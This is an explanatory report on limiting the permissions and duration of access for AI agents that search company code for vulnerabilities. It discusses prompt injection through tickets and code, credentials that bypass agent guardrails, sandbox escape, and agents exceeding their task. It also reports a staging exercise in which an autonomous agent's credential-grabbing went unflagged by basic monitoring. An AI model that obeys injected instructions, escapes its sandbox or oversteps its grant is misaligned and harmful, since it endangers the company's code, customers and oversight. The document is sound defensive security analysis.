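# Least-privilege and time-limited access for AI agents that search for software vulnerabilities

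## AI agents that look for software flaws, and how access is granted to them

Companies now use AI agents to search their own software for security flaws. These agents are language models that can open files, run commands and query other systems, choosing each step as they go. They need access to source code, and often to bug trackers and test systems, and an attacker who steals that access or manipulates an agent can misuse it. Companies can limit this danger by giving an agent only the permissions its task requires (least privilege) and only while the task is under way (time-limited access). Computer scientists described least privilege in the 1970s with human users and ordinary programs in mind, and AI agents do not closely resemble either.

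### Scanners and scanning agents

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owners meant to prevent. Suppose an online shop's refund page checks that a customer has logged in, but not that the order belongs to that customer. Any customer could then trigger refunds on other people's orders, though nothing crashes and no single line of code looks wrong. Whether something is a vulnerability depends largely on what the developers intended. Peter Stöckli, a security researcher at the code-hosting company GitHub, points out in Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* that a software library may be designed to execute commands. That ability is a vulnerability only if it is an unintended side effect, and it is exploitable only if data from untrusted people can reach the function that executes the commands.

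Conventional code scanners look for flaws with fixed methods. Static scanners parse the source code and flag patterns that their rules list as dangerous, while dynamic scanners send inputs to a running program and record how it responds. Both do poorly with the refund page because its flaw is a missing check. A language model has a better chance of finding it. Stöckli considers such models especially good at finding inconsistencies, and the refund page is inconsistent with similar pages if they all check who owns the order.

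A scanning agent is an AI model with tools and credentials that searches code or running systems for vulnerabilities. It chooses what to read, which tools to call and what to try next based on what it has just found. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare observed this when it ran Anthropic's model Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own repositories (stores of a program's source code and its history). According to Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model writes code that should trigger a suspected bug, then compiles and runs it in a scratch environment. If the attempt fails, the model uses the result to adjust its hypothesis and tries again.

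The agents' results are uneven. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) reports that a single run of the company's early audit instructions found only about half the bugs that several runs would catch. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026), a guide from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, describes how a model can go wrong over a long input, detecting unsafe data on line 10 but losing track of the code on line 500 that makes the data safe.

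Czarniak also doubts that agents can reliably confirm flaws like the one in the refund page. A missing permission check gives no sign as clear as the crash that a memory error produces. To judge whether the check is needed, the agent would have to know what the business intended, which source code rarely records. This is somewhat at odds with Stöckli's experience, though noticing that a check is missing is easier than proving that it should be there. Some organisations try to supply the missing context by connecting agents to internal wikis, design documents and issue trackers, which means giving them access to much more than code.

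*Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2026) divides a vulnerability-finding agent into the model, a harness and a "playbook" of audit procedure. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, runs its actions and applies limits. The harness matters most for access because the model only produces text, which the harness turns into actions such as opening a file or making a network request.

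### Inside Mandiant's harness

Mandiant calls its system the Agentic Vulnerability Discovery Harness, or AVDH. By August 2026, its consultants had used it for ten months on tens of millions of lines of code and had collected tens of thousands of findings. In Google Cloud's *Staying Ahead of Adversarial AI Through Agentic Source Code Review* (2026), Mandiant explains the design and reports that the harness found over 100 genuine critical vulnerabilities in two days during one investigation into stolen source code. Its work on web extensions and open-source projects has also led to 12 entries in CVE, the public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability a number, with another dozen being disclosed. These are Mandiant's own figures, and the post gives no rate of false alarms.

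The agents work in a fixed sequence, each passing its output to the next. An Explorer agent first works out what the program is for and marks directories to skip, such as those that hold only tests. It sends specialist agents to examine particular areas, such as login and permissions. Another agent combines their notes into a threat model, which describes which parts of the program outsiders can reach and how an attacker might get in. The analysis then pauses until a Mandiant consultant verifies the threat model.

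After that, Discovery agents on a small, fast model go through every file in scope and list the entry points, where input reaches the program. The refund page would be one. For each entry point, an Enrichment agent collects relevant information from across the codebase, since the permission check for a page may be several files away. It also decides which analysis should follow. An Access Control agent examines who can reach the function and should find the missing ownership check. A Data Flow Analysis agent traces user input to see whether it reaches a dangerous operation, such as a database command that an attacker could rewrite. Mandiant has both agents suggest a wide range of possible flaws, then filters the results by a confidence threshold that the consultant sets.

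Several Validation agents then assess each hypothesis. Mandiant runs them at a high "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more varied, so that they cover more possibilities. Another agent weighs their verdicts and marks the hypothesis as confirmed, disproven, or rejected because it does not fit the threat model or is not a vulnerability. A human consultant then tests each confirmed finding by carrying out the attack with proof-of-concept code, a small working demonstration, to check that the flaw is real and that no other safeguard blocks the attack. Mandiant discards findings that fail this test.

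In AVDH, the agents read and reason, and people carry out the final attack. In the Cloudflare trial, the model ran the attack code itself, which requires more permissions than reading does.

Other organisations have built similar systems. Cloudflare took about six weeks to get from its first audit session to a harness that could cover 128 repositories. Google has released Mantis, an open-source framework for finding, validating, reproducing and fixing flaws (InfoQ, *Google Mantis*, 2026). For the first half of 2026, the security firm VulnCheck counted 1,061 vulnerabilities that it could trace to AI-assisted discovery (Joos, *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, 2026). Public counts probably miss most of the activity. Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic let invited organisations use Mythos Preview, produced more than 23,000 findings and, according to Joos, 126 published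 entries. False alarms, duplicates and delays will account for some of that gap, and flaws in a company's private code usually never get a public entry.

### Who may do what

A hypothetical company has 400 repositories, 3 of which hold its payments service, which charges and refunds customers. The service has one ticket project, a shared list of bug reports and tasks. The company runs its live system in a production cloud account and a test copy, with no real users or data, in a separate staging account. Once a week, an AI agent spends four hours scanning the payments service.

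When the scan begins, the agent's harness requests the payments code from the code host, the service that stores the repositories. The agent is a *principal*, which is any human or machine identity to which a system grants permissions. Ana, a developer at the same company, is another principal. Software usually acts through a *service account*, an account that belongs to a program rather than a person. For example, the nightly job that compiles the company's code logs in through a service account. The harness includes a *credential* with its request, which is a secret or token that a principal uses to prove its identity or permissions. This credential is a long random string. Ana's password is also a credential.

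*Authentication* establishes who is making a request. The code host does this by checking that the token is genuine and belongs to the scanning agent. *Authorization* determines what that principal may do. The host might let the agent read the payments code but not the payroll code, even though the token is genuine in both cases. A credential's *scope* is the set of actions and resources it covers, such as reading the 3 payments repositories. A *grant* is a set of permitted actions on named resources that the company gives to one principal for a stated period, such as permission for the scanning agent to read these 3 repositories for the next four hours.

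### Least privilege and the length of access

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defined "principal", "authenticate" and "authorize" in nearly their present senses, and described the principal as the unit of accountability in a computer system. It also gave the classic statement of least privilege, that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. A program without write access to a file cannot damage it, whether through a bug or on an attacker's behalf. The idea came from Jerome Saltzer's work on Multics, an early computer system that many people shared at once. *Security Design Principles* (2012) traces the tutorial back to a 1974 article in which he listed five design principles from that experience.

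*What is just-in-time access?*, an IBM explainer by Badman and Kosinski (2026), treats least privilege as a limit on how long a principal keeps its permissions, as well as on how many systems it can touch and what it can do there. People tend to focus on the systems and actions and overlook the duration. *Standing access* persists whether or not any work is under way. The explainer gives the example of an administrator who needs a database a few times a month but can reconfigure it at any hour. At the invented company, an agent with standing access would hold its permissions for all 168 hours of the week and use them for four.

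*Just-in-time access* removes the hours when a permission is held but not used. A principal proves its identity and requests a specific resource for a set time. If the request is approved, the permission has a built-in expiry, and the system withdraws it when the task or the period ends. Sometimes a person approves the request. Saltzer and Schroeder called such a step a "prescript", a rule that applies before access and leaves room for human judgment about the need. A service account that makes thousands of requests a day cannot wait for that judgment, so in the systems that Badman and Kosinski describe, a written policy approves routine requests and people review only the sensitive ones. IBM sells software for this and its explainer presents the benefits favorably, but its point about unused permissions is still valid.

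### Neither an employee nor a fixed program

An employee usually gets access by role. When Ana joins the payments team, she receives everything a payments developer might need, because nobody can rewrite her permissions for each new task. Companies accept the excess access because Ana works at human speed, is accountable for what she does, and would be suspicious of a comment in a file that told her to send customer records to a stranger.

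Engineers can set stricter access limits for a program with fixed code, such as a nightly job, because they can read the code, list the systems it contacts and permit only those. The list stays correct until someone changes the code.

No fixed list of steps exists for a scanning agent, because the model picks its steps as it goes and may take another path through the same repositories next week. The number of agents can also vary. At Cloudflare, the agents that hunt for bugs can start further agents, which handle between 9% and 20% of tasks across all the repositories, depending on the model. Treating an agent like an employee doesn't work well either, because it can act faster than a person can follow, it bears no responsibility, and it can take text in the material it reads as instructions, which security researchers call prompt injection. Because of prompt injection, Czarniak tells companies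 to treat their own codebase as untrusted input.

Many companies give AI agents the same access as an employee. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, describes agents that receive a static set of credentials covering everything the role might ever need. Noyan argues that access by role was always a compromise, which companies accepted because they could not tailor a person's permissions to each task. An agent's task, however, arrives as text, which another program can read before the work starts. That program has to sit outside the agent. Older designs trusted a principal to hold its own credentials and pass on reduced ones, but Noyan argues that nobody should trust a language model to do this.

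Noyan tested the proposal with 600 written tasks for a fictional company. Compared with granting everything, limits by department removed 27.9% of the permissions, weighted by risk. Adding a small model that read each task description and predicted which permissions the task needed raised the figure to 84.4%. However, about one task in five then lost a permission it needed, roughly double the 10% limit Noyan had set beforehand for real use. The evidence comes from one independent researcher's work on synthetic data, and Noyan concedes that an attacker who can alter the task description can also mislead the small model.

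A weekly security scan is easier to handle than most of those tasks. The invented company knows in advance which three repositories the scan will cover and that it will take four hours, so no model has to infer the scope or duration from a sentence of text. Czarniak also recommends a workable way to establish who answers for the agent, which is to give each agent its own machine identity, with narrow permissions, that traces back to a human controller.

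## Which systems a scanning agent needs to reach

The invented company's weekly scan has seven steps. The agent reads the payments code, follows its connections into other repositories, tests any flaw it suspects, checks whether someone has already reported it, files a ticket, proposes a fix, and judges whether an attacker could reach the flaw in the live service. The table lists the least access each step needs and a wider right that a company might grant to save effort.

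| Step | System | Minimum right | Wider right that saves effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the code | Code host | Read the 3 payments repositories | Read all 400 repositories and any new ones |
| Trace it into other repositories | Code host | Read the named repositories that share code with payments | Read all 400 repositories |
| Test a suspected flaw | Sandbox or staging account | Run code with no outside network; log in to staging as a test customer | Open internet access; administrator rights in staging |
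| Check for duplicates | Ticket system | Read the payments ticket project | Read every project and the internal wiki |
| File a ticket | Ticket system | Create tickets in the payments project | Edit and close tickets in every project |
| Propose a fix | Code host | None, if the agent hands over its patch as text | Write to code, build jobs and repository settings |
| Judge exposure in production | Records of how the live service is set up | Read a copy of the payments service's settings | Log in to the production account |

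A sandbox is an isolated space where code can run without affecting other systems. The minimum rights are based on how existing agents do each step, and a company's setup may require slightly more or less.

Cloudflare's harness does nearly all of this work with two linked systems. They run on different models so that one can check the other's conclusions. The discovery system maps a repository, has agents look for particular kinds of flaw, tries to disprove what they report, and traces the remaining flaws into other repositories. The validation system removes duplicates, judges whether each flaw matters in production, and drafts a fix. By June 2026, discovery had produced 20,799 candidates, of which 12,057 remained after its checks. Findings from another harness brought the total to 13,841. Validation then removed 5,442 duplicates and 1,154 findings that were low-risk or assigned to the wrong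 repository, which left 7,245 for engineers to act on.

To discover vulnerabilities, an agent needs little more than the code and somewhere to run it. It needs access to tickets, the internal wiki and production settings only to validate what it finds.

### Reading and tracing code

To read code on GitHub, a program needs two permissions, *contents* for the files and *metadata* for basic facts about the repository. The bigger decision is how many repositories those permissions cover. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says customers who install its scanning product, AWS Security Agent, can select particular repositories or allow access to all current and future ones. For the invented company, that means either 3 repositories or at least 400. OpenAI's *Codex Security*, the help page for a similar product, recommends starting with a small set, mainly because onboarding and sharing findings still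 take manual work.

Tracing whether an attacker can reach a bug makes it harder to limit access to a small set of repositories. Suppose the payments service relies on a shared library in a fourth repository to check who has logged in. A bug in that library is dangerous only if an outsider's input can reach it, and that input might come through payments, the shop's website or an internal tool. When Cloudflare's harness confirms a flaw in a shared library, it starts a tracing agent for every repository that uses the library. Each agent uses an index of which code calls which function to decide whether an attacker's input reaches the bug. If it does, the harness adds new hunting tasks in that repository. Cloudflare considers this the most important stage because it identifies which flaws an attacker can reach.

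An ordinary program, without a language model, can index a company's code and list the repositories that use a library. The company can then give the agent read access to those repositories by name. Without such a list, there is a good reason to let the agent read everything, since nobody knows at the start of a scan which repositories a trace will enter. The index needs limits too, because an agent that can search it freely can learn about the payroll code without opening a payroll file. GitLab, another code host, has an index of this kind called Orbit. According to SC Media, Orbit shows an agent only what its assignment covers or what the person it acts for could already see.

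Agents don't necessarily work better when they read more. Cloudflare found that a model lost focus when told to find vulnerabilities in a whole repository, but worked much more like a human researcher when told to look for one kind of flaw in one function. Cloudflare also keeps each agent's context window, the text a model can take into account at once, less than a quarter full, because models start to make things up when it fills. The harness covers 128 repositories, but each agent works on a small part of one task at a time, so its access could be just as narrow.

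### Testing a suspected flaw

An agent can test many flaws in a sandbox without touching any live system. Cloudflare's agents do this, and their results improved most when engineers gave them a sandbox where they could crash programs. But Cloudflare warns that if the harness itself runs in Docker, a common tool for packaging and isolating software, the sandbox won't start until engineers switch off two Linux protections that restrict what programs in a container can do. An agent that escaped the sandbox would then face fewer barriers, so the machine that hosts the harness should hold nothing else of value.

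Tests often need software from the internet, and sometimes a password to download it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes how Codex Cloud, the company's hosted coding service, handles this in two phases. The setup phase has network access and any secrets it needs to install the software. The service then removes the secrets and starts the agent, which works offline unless the customer has turned on internet access. Codex Security works on repositories that customers have connected through this service, according to OpenAI's *Codex Security setup*.

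To test the refund page from the earlier example, the agent needs a running copy of the payments service and two test customers. Compiling a fragment of the page would prove little, because the flaw appears only when one customer asks for a refund on another customer's order. In Amazon's product, the agent sends requests to the application using an identity called an "actor role". AWS advises customers to give this role the same access as the users it imitates. For the refund test, that is an ordinary customer's access, with no administrator rights.

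The running copy does not have to be in the staging account. A testing agent from Bright Security starts the application from its source code inside a temporary session hosted by GitHub and attacks it there. The company says the tool is not meant for scanning production addresses.

Testing the cloud account itself requires broader rights, and the published advice on granting them is inconsistent. Amazon's product uses a separate "service role" to inspect the customer's network, permissions and logs during a test. AWS tells customers to grant this role only the minimum permissions, but its sample policy covers every resource in the account and includes permission to open files in S3, Amazon's file storage. If the invented company copied that policy into its production account, the agent could read stored customer records unless another rule blocked it. A narrower policy would cover only the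 payments service's resources and exclude permission to read file contents. AWS runs the tests only against web domains that the customer has proved it controls.

When one of Cloudflare's agents finds partway through a test that it lacks a tool or information, it can add a request to a central "wishlist". One agent asked for a virtual machine running the FreeBSD operating system so that it could confirm an attack from start to finish. Others have asked for build environments or production configuration files. Once a person supplies the missing item, the harness runs the task again.

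Cloudflare's engineers connected a conventional static scanner, expecting the hunting agents to need it, but the agents never used it in a month of runs. This suggests that engineers are not very good at guessing what an agent will need, which is a reason to start with little access and add more on request. But the agents added 25,472 requests to their wishlist, or about 200 per repository, which is too many for a person to consider carefully. The harness can meet some of them automatically, for example by rebuilding a container with different software.

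### Duplicates, tickets and fixes

Duplicates made up 39% of the findings in Cloudflare's validation system, so checking for them saves engineers a lot of work. The check covers earlier findings and existing tickets in the Jira tracking system. Comparing every finding with every other would take too long, so ordinary code first looks for shared files, functions and unusual terms, then gives the agent a short list. The agent decides whether a single fix would resolve several of the entries. In a design like this, the ordinary code could have permission to search tickets, and the agent would see only the ones on its list. Less ticket text would then reach the model, which matters because attackers can hide instructions in tickets.

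An agent can also report a flaw without access to the ticket system. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, the company's Claude Security product can send its findings to a customer's own tools through webhooks, which are automatic messages to an address the customer chooses. At the invented company, a short program could receive each message and open a ticket in the payments project. Only that program would need a credential for the ticket system.

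Developers on GitHub usually propose a fix through a pull request, a set of changes that others can review before merging it into the main branch. Atlassian's *Set up Claude Agent for Jira* lists read and write access to contents and pull requests as the minimum for an agent that works this way. It advises customers who use GitHub's fine-grained tokens to name the repositories that the agent may modify. Even then, an agent with write access to contents could change the main branch directly unless the repository has rules that require review.

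The agent that finds a flaw does not need this permission, because it can supply its patch as text. Cloudflare's hunting agents include a proposed patch with each finding they confirm, and a separate Fixer agent applies it. The Fixer runs a test that should fail before the change and pass afterwards, and the harness blocks the change if the test still fails. The Fixer never merges code, so a person must review the result. Cloudflare became cautious after an earlier trial in which a few of the model's patches fixed the original bug but broke something else. OpenAI also leaves the decision to people, who can turn a patch from Codex Security into a pull request. Anthropic opens suggested patches in its coding tool, Claude Code, where users can review them.

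### What commercial products request

Commercial scanning products often combine these steps in one GitHub app, and the permissions they request go well beyond reading code. ProjectDiscovery, Semgrep, OX Security and Amazon publish lists of the permissions their apps request. OX Security offers a read-only app and a default app that can also make changes, and Amazon offers a similar choice. The help pages for Codex Security and Claude Security explain how to connect repositories but don't list individual permissions.

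In GitHub's terms, *issues* are tickets, *checks* are the pass or fail marks on a pull request, and *workflows* are files that define jobs for GitHub to run automatically. *Actions* covers running those jobs. *Administration* covers repository settings, including the rules that protect the main branch.

| Product | To scan code | For comments, tickets and fixes | Other permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
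| ProjectDiscovery Neo | Read contents and metadata | Write pull requests, issues and checks | Read organisation members |
| Semgrep, app for managed scans and AI features | Read contents and metadata | Write pull requests and security events; write contents for automatic fixes | Write actions, workflows, secrets and two configuration files; read checks and members |
| OX Security, read-only | Read contents and metadata | Write checks | Read 21 other categories |
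| OX Security, default | Read contents and metadata | Write contents, pull requests, issues, checks and workflows | Write actions, administration, members and organisation administration; read 15 other categories |
| AWS Security Agent, per AWS | Read contents and metadata | Write contents and pull requests, unless the customer chooses read-only | Read administration and organisation administration |
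| Codex Security, per OpenAI | Customer connects chosen repositories; permissions not listed | Drafts patches for people to review | Not listed |
| Claude Security, per Anthropic | Customer installs a GitHub app; permissions not listed | Sends findings by webhook; opens patches in a coding session | Not listed |

All four published lists include the right to read contents and metadata, and a basic scan of the code needs nothing else. OX Security labels each permission as required, optional or reserved. Of the 25 permissions its default app requests, reading metadata and reading contents are required. Another 11 are reserved for features it has not yet released, and refusing them changes nothing for the customer. Some optional permissions support other kinds of scanning, such as read access to administration, which lets the product detect that a repository allows changes without review.

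The write permissions in OX Security's default app are much more powerful. Permission to change administration settings lets the app remove the rules that protect the main branch, and permission to change members lets it make a collaborator an administrator. The company wants these permissions so that customers can correct bad settings with one click. It states that its software makes each change only after a customer's explicit action, but GitHub would accept the same changes without that action from anyone who held the app's credentials.

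Semgrep requests several of its permissions for installation and maintenance. Permission to write secrets lets it store its own token in a repository, although Semgrep says it can see only the names of a customer's secrets. Permission to write workflows lets it add the file that makes scans run automatically. A company might need these permissions once per repository, but the app keeps them while it is installed. Developers could add the file and token by hand, but that would take longer.

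A flaw in a UK government repository shows why control over workflows is valuable. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month in which teams from nine government organisations scanned their public code with AI. One team found an old workflow that started whenever someone posted a specially structured comment on an open pull request. An outsider could have put commands in the comment, and the workflow would have run them on the machine that handled automated jobs. The outsider might then have extracted the machine's secrets and tokens, including a GitHub token, and used them to manipulate other pull requests. An app with permission to write both contents and workflows could create such a workflow.

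For the invented company's weekly scan, a read-only app on the 3 payments repositories would be enough if developers read the findings outside GitHub. Commenting on pull requests would require adding one write permission. The company could keep automatic fixes in a separate app with its own credential.

### Two weeks in a staging environment

These lists cover code and tickets, but an agent can also look for flaws in a running cloud system. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tried this on its own researchers' platform in a two-week exercise, which it describes in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*. The agents worked in a staging copy that had the same defences and monitoring as production but was completely independent of it and contained no real data. AISI assumed that an attacker already had an ordinary researcher's command-line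 access to a developer's virtual machine and wanted to gain further permissions, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials.

AISI tried three methods, using several models:

- **Source code analysis.** Engineers pointed a commercial coding agent at a private repository and asked it to act as a security reviewer.
- **Automated probing.** A model ran as an autonomous agent in the staging environment. It started with a researcher's access and had to reach information that a researcher should not be able to read.
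- **Human-led testing.** A security researcher directed a coding agent and approved each action before it ran. The researcher pursued the best leads by hand while the model kept searching.

The code analysis was the easiest to start but took the most human time. It produced the most reports rated high or critical. When an experienced engineer who knew the code reviewed them, many were less serious than their ratings or could not be exploited in practice. Some described deliberate trade-offs by AISI, and others described weaknesses that another part of the code already handled. AISI had a second model filter some of the reports before engineers checked them, but it still needed its most experienced engineers to pick out the important ones.

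Automated probing and human-led testing both found a serious flaw in how the platform kept its users apart. An ordinary user could chain five steps to get into other people's workloads and data without those people doing anything. AISI's engineers could follow the attack once they saw it, but they thought a routine review would have been unlikely to find it. One model found the attack for less than £150 in tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. The whole project used less than £1,000 in tokens, not counting two weeks of staff time.

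In AISI's monitoring, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system, which scanned the cloud environment and had a small sensor on each machine, flagged some of the aggressive behaviour as abnormal, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials and some unexpected traffic leaving the staging environment. A real attacker who behaved like the agent might therefore have gone unnoticed at an organisation with only basic alerts.

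The exercise is good evidence that access to a running system is useful. The two methods that used one gave more conclusive results than reading code did, but they also took more human preparation, which may explain part of the difference. The exercise is also evidence that the running system doesn't have to be the production one, because AISI says the findings applied equally to its production platform.

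That result depends on how closely staging resembles production. AISI defines its cloud setup in code, which makes it easier to build matching copies. At a company whose engineers adjust production by hand, the staging copy may have different flaws. The agents could also attack freely because the staging environment held no real data and was cut off from production. A staging account with a copy of the customer database, or with a password that also works in production, would be much riskier.

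### Whether the agent needs production access

Jamie Dicken, a product security leader at GitLab, argues that agents need more context than code alone provides. She says agents that understand how software fits together can tell whether an attacker could reach a flaw, so engineers don't have to treat every finding as an emergency. GitLab's Orbit therefore maps deployments and build pipelines as well as code. Dicken told SC Media that the effectiveness of GitLab's own security agents "skyrocketed" after Orbit's release, but the article includes no measurements, and GitLab has a commercial interest in the claim.

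AWS also favours wide coverage. Its *AGENTSEC09-BP01 Integrate AI-powered vulnerability scanning across the development lifecycle* recommends scanning design documents, code changes and deployed applications, so that companies can check whether their protections hold under realistic conditions. In one example, an administrator's page exposes a database password. A static scanner does not flag the page because the code works as its developers intended, and a dynamic scanner never sees it because it browses the site as an ordinary user. According to AWS, its own agent finds the problem by reading the source code and documentation.

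This example supports giving an agent more documents, which is different from giving it access to production. The Judgment agent in Cloudflare's harness searches the internal wiki, Jira, the code's history and configuration files to work out whether a flaw applies to the live service, and checks that the flaw still exists in the latest version of the code. These are largely records about production, which an agent can read without being able to log in to a live server. Cloudflare says the harness runs in its test environments and that nothing writes to production until a person has approved a trial run.

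For the refund page, the agent would need to know whether the page is live and whether another system checks who owns the order before the request arrives. The company could export those settings each week, remove any passwords, and give the agent the copy. Exports go out of date, though, and a wiki page may describe a system that engineers have since replaced. If a serious finding depended on a detail from either source, an engineer who already had production access could check it in a few minutes.

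The UK government teams worked in a similar way with even less access. They scanned only code that was already public, and their models traced flaws from one service into another without access to production. In one team, a member checked every line and confirmed whether each flaw was exposed. Across the nine organisations, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre counted 407 findings, including critical weaknesses that could have let attackers bypass logins or run their own commands. Some were already known and covered by other protections. The tokens cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding, before staff time.

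New Zealand's national cyber security agency advises companies that an agent looking for vulnerabilities should ideally have access only to a testing or development environment, not production (NCSC-NZ, *Frontier AI*, June 2026). The agent should also run in a sandbox, under a service account with only the permissions it needs. The agency is concerned that an agent could accidentally leak information or disrupt systems. It also points out that using a hosted AI service may mean sending source code to the company that runs it, which restricting access to production would not prevent.

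Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports that in May 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) listed access to production, model permissions, data retention and the legal jurisdiction of hosted models among the risks. The NCSC also warned that finding more flaws can make an organisation less secure if it has no process for fixing them. An agent with wide access can easily produce more findings than a small team can handle.

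The word "ideally" in New Zealand's advice allows for exceptions, and some are justified. Staging tests would miss a production setting that an engineer changed by hand, or an old account that exists only in the live system. The company could look for such problems by testing the live site from outside with an ordinary customer account, which requires no internal permissions but could still disrupt the service. It could also let an agent read the payments service's production settings for a single check. None of the projects described here ran the same scan with and without production access, so it is not known how much an agent misses without it. But agents have found serious flaws without production access, and a mistake in production would affect real customers, so the company should have to justify each exception.

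### Sensitive code and low-risk tasks

A payments service's source code is sensitive, and a list of its unfixed flaws is even more sensitive. Scanning it is therefore hard to reconcile with the joint guidance that six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the United States issued on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, the agencies want organisations to use AI agents primarily for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to avoid giving them broad access to sensitive data. The guide itself, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), also advises organisations to consider whether another solution to a repetitive task would carry less risk.

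The agencies do not seem to read this advice strictly, although a strict reading would rule out the weekly scan. New Zealand's agency, NCSC-NZ, helped write the joint guide and refers readers to it for more detail on using AI to find vulnerabilities. TechInformed describes the low-risk tasks as a starting point, after which organisations can give agents more autonomy. The UK government took roughly this approach when it scanned public code first and left private code for a second phase.

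A company that follows this order has to leave its most important code until later, even though attackers most want to exploit that code. The NCSC's guidance on finding vulnerabilities recommends starting with the external attack surface, the systems that outsiders can reach, and Digital Watch reports no exception for sensitive ones. An online payments service would be among the first systems to scan. The invented company can still serve the aims of both pieces of advice if it scans the payments code early but gives the agent very little power over it. The agent could begin with read access to the 3 repositories and a sandbox with no network connection, while Ana's team files the tickets and writes the fixes.

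## Why excess permission enlarges the damage, and the case of stolen credentials

A narrow grant is less convenient for the invented company, because someone has to extend it when a trace leads into another repository. Whether it is worth the inconvenience depends on how much more damage a wider grant would allow if someone stole the agent's credential or took control of the agent.

### Reach, blast radius and maximum completed effect

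OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies' security managers, defines three terms for what an agent could do. An agent's *reach*, or "reachable surface", is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can contact. Its *blast radius* is the harm still possible after the company enforces its security controls. Its *maximum completed effect* is the most consequential outcome it can produce before another independent decision is required.

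Suppose the payments agent can write code to its 3 repositories, but the code host merges nothing into the main branch until Ana approves it. Unreviewed changes to the main branch are then outside the blast radius, because the most the agent can do by writing code is propose a change for her to review. If the company also lets the agent change repository settings, the agent can delete the approval rule and merge its own work. If the company deploys its main branch automatically, the blast radius then extends to new code in the live payments service.

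Approval steps do less to limit what an agent reads than what it does. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. A person who approves each reply controls what the agent sends that way, but by then the agent has read the sensitive records and may have another permitted way to disclose them. OpenAI therefore recommends limiting both what data an agent can read and where it can send data. A scanning agent spends most of its time reading, so approval steps alone give a company limited protection.

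*Excess permission* is any permission a company has granted beyond what the task uses. If the weekly scan uses 3 repositories and its token covers 400, access to the other 397 is excess. The count is only a rough guide to the danger, since permission to change one repository's settings can matter more than permission to read a hundred repositories.

### The argument for removing unused permissions

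The argument has four premises:

1. Some failure will occur. Someone will steal a credential or manipulate an agent, a person will misconfigure its access, or the agent will exceed its task.
2. Whoever controls the agent or its credential can use every permission that the company granted.
3. The grant therefore sets the worst case.
4. Removing the permissions that the task does not use costs no findings.

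None of the four is quite true as stated. If all of them were, an unused permission would add to the possible damage without benefiting the company.

If removing a permission has no drawbacks, any chance that the agent will fail, however small, is reason enough to remove it. The likelihood of failure matters only when removal causes problems, for example when developers have to spend time approving requests. Nobody can show that a particular company's agent will fail in a particular year, but small risks add up. A 5% chance each year comes to about 40% over ten years.

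An attacker may not be able to use every permission, because later checks, such as Ana's approval, can block some actions. How much a check helps depends on where it is. If the harness stops the agent from opening payroll files, it restrains a manipulated agent but not a thief who has copied the token, because the thief can send requests straight to the code host. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn in joint guidance that someone using a trusted agent's identity can bypass the guardrails on its behaviour. OpenAI recommends enforcing authorization separately at the resource itself, which here is the code host. The agencies add that the resource has to keep checking permissions, because if a system evaluates them only at startup, an attacker can exploit an outdated decision to allow access.

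A thief who steals an agent's credentials can use every permission they grant, except where the system that holds the data imposes a further check. Branch rules on the code host are one such check, but instructions to the model don't restrict a thief who uses the credentials directly.

The worst case can also be worse than an agent's permissions suggest. According to the agencies, an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce. But the data an agent is allowed to read may include passwords for other systems. An agent with permission to read tickets can in effect use any working password that a colleague pasted into one. To estimate the worst case, a company has to follow such passwords to the systems they open, and then look for more passwords there.

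The last premise, that removing unused permissions loses no findings, is true almost by definition, but it is hard to know which permissions a task will use. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) shows how quickly the permissions an agent needs can change. If a user asks the agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, it needs only to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, it needs different permissions. The paper concludes that the least-privilege policy for an agent is known only once someone has specified the task, and that restrictive permissions can make an agent less useful.

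Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*. They propose a framework that creates a temporary agent for each task, gives it only the information the task requires, and then discards it. In their tests, the framework substantially reduced privacy risks while keeping agents useful. However, it is a conceptual design for personal assistants that do tasks such as booking trips. It is easier to hide a traveller's card number from an agent looking for flights than to predict which shared library an agent will need to read while tracing a payments bug.

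For the weekly scan, the company can compare the grant with the logs of the last few scans, remove any permission that none of them used, and restore it if the agent needs it. This might delay the discovery of a flaw by a week. It would be worse if the agent were refused access to a file and reported nothing. To prevent that, the harness should record every refusal next to the finding it interrupted, so that a person can tell an unfinished trace from one that found no problem.

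### Harm inside the necessary grant

Removing excess permission cannot prevent harm that the necessary permissions allow. An agent has to read the payments code to scan it, so anyone who steals its token can read that code too. The thief can then scan it for flaws, probably about as cheaply as the UK government teams scanned their public code.

The list of unpatched findings is an even better target. Each entry gives the location of a flaw and how to reach it, and many include code that triggers it. A thief with the list can skip the search and most of the false alarms. Some entries will be minor or wrong, but an attacker may need only one that works. Cancelling the stolen token doesn't make the copied list less useful, because each entry keeps its value until developers release a fix. If a company finds flaws much faster than it fixes them, the list becomes more useful to a thief over time.

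An agent has to produce findings, but it doesn't need to read all the old ones. If a small program files the tickets and ordinary code picks out the few older findings that are likely duplicates, an attacker who took over the agent during a scan would see only those and the scan's own findings, rather than the whole backlog of unfixed vulnerabilities.

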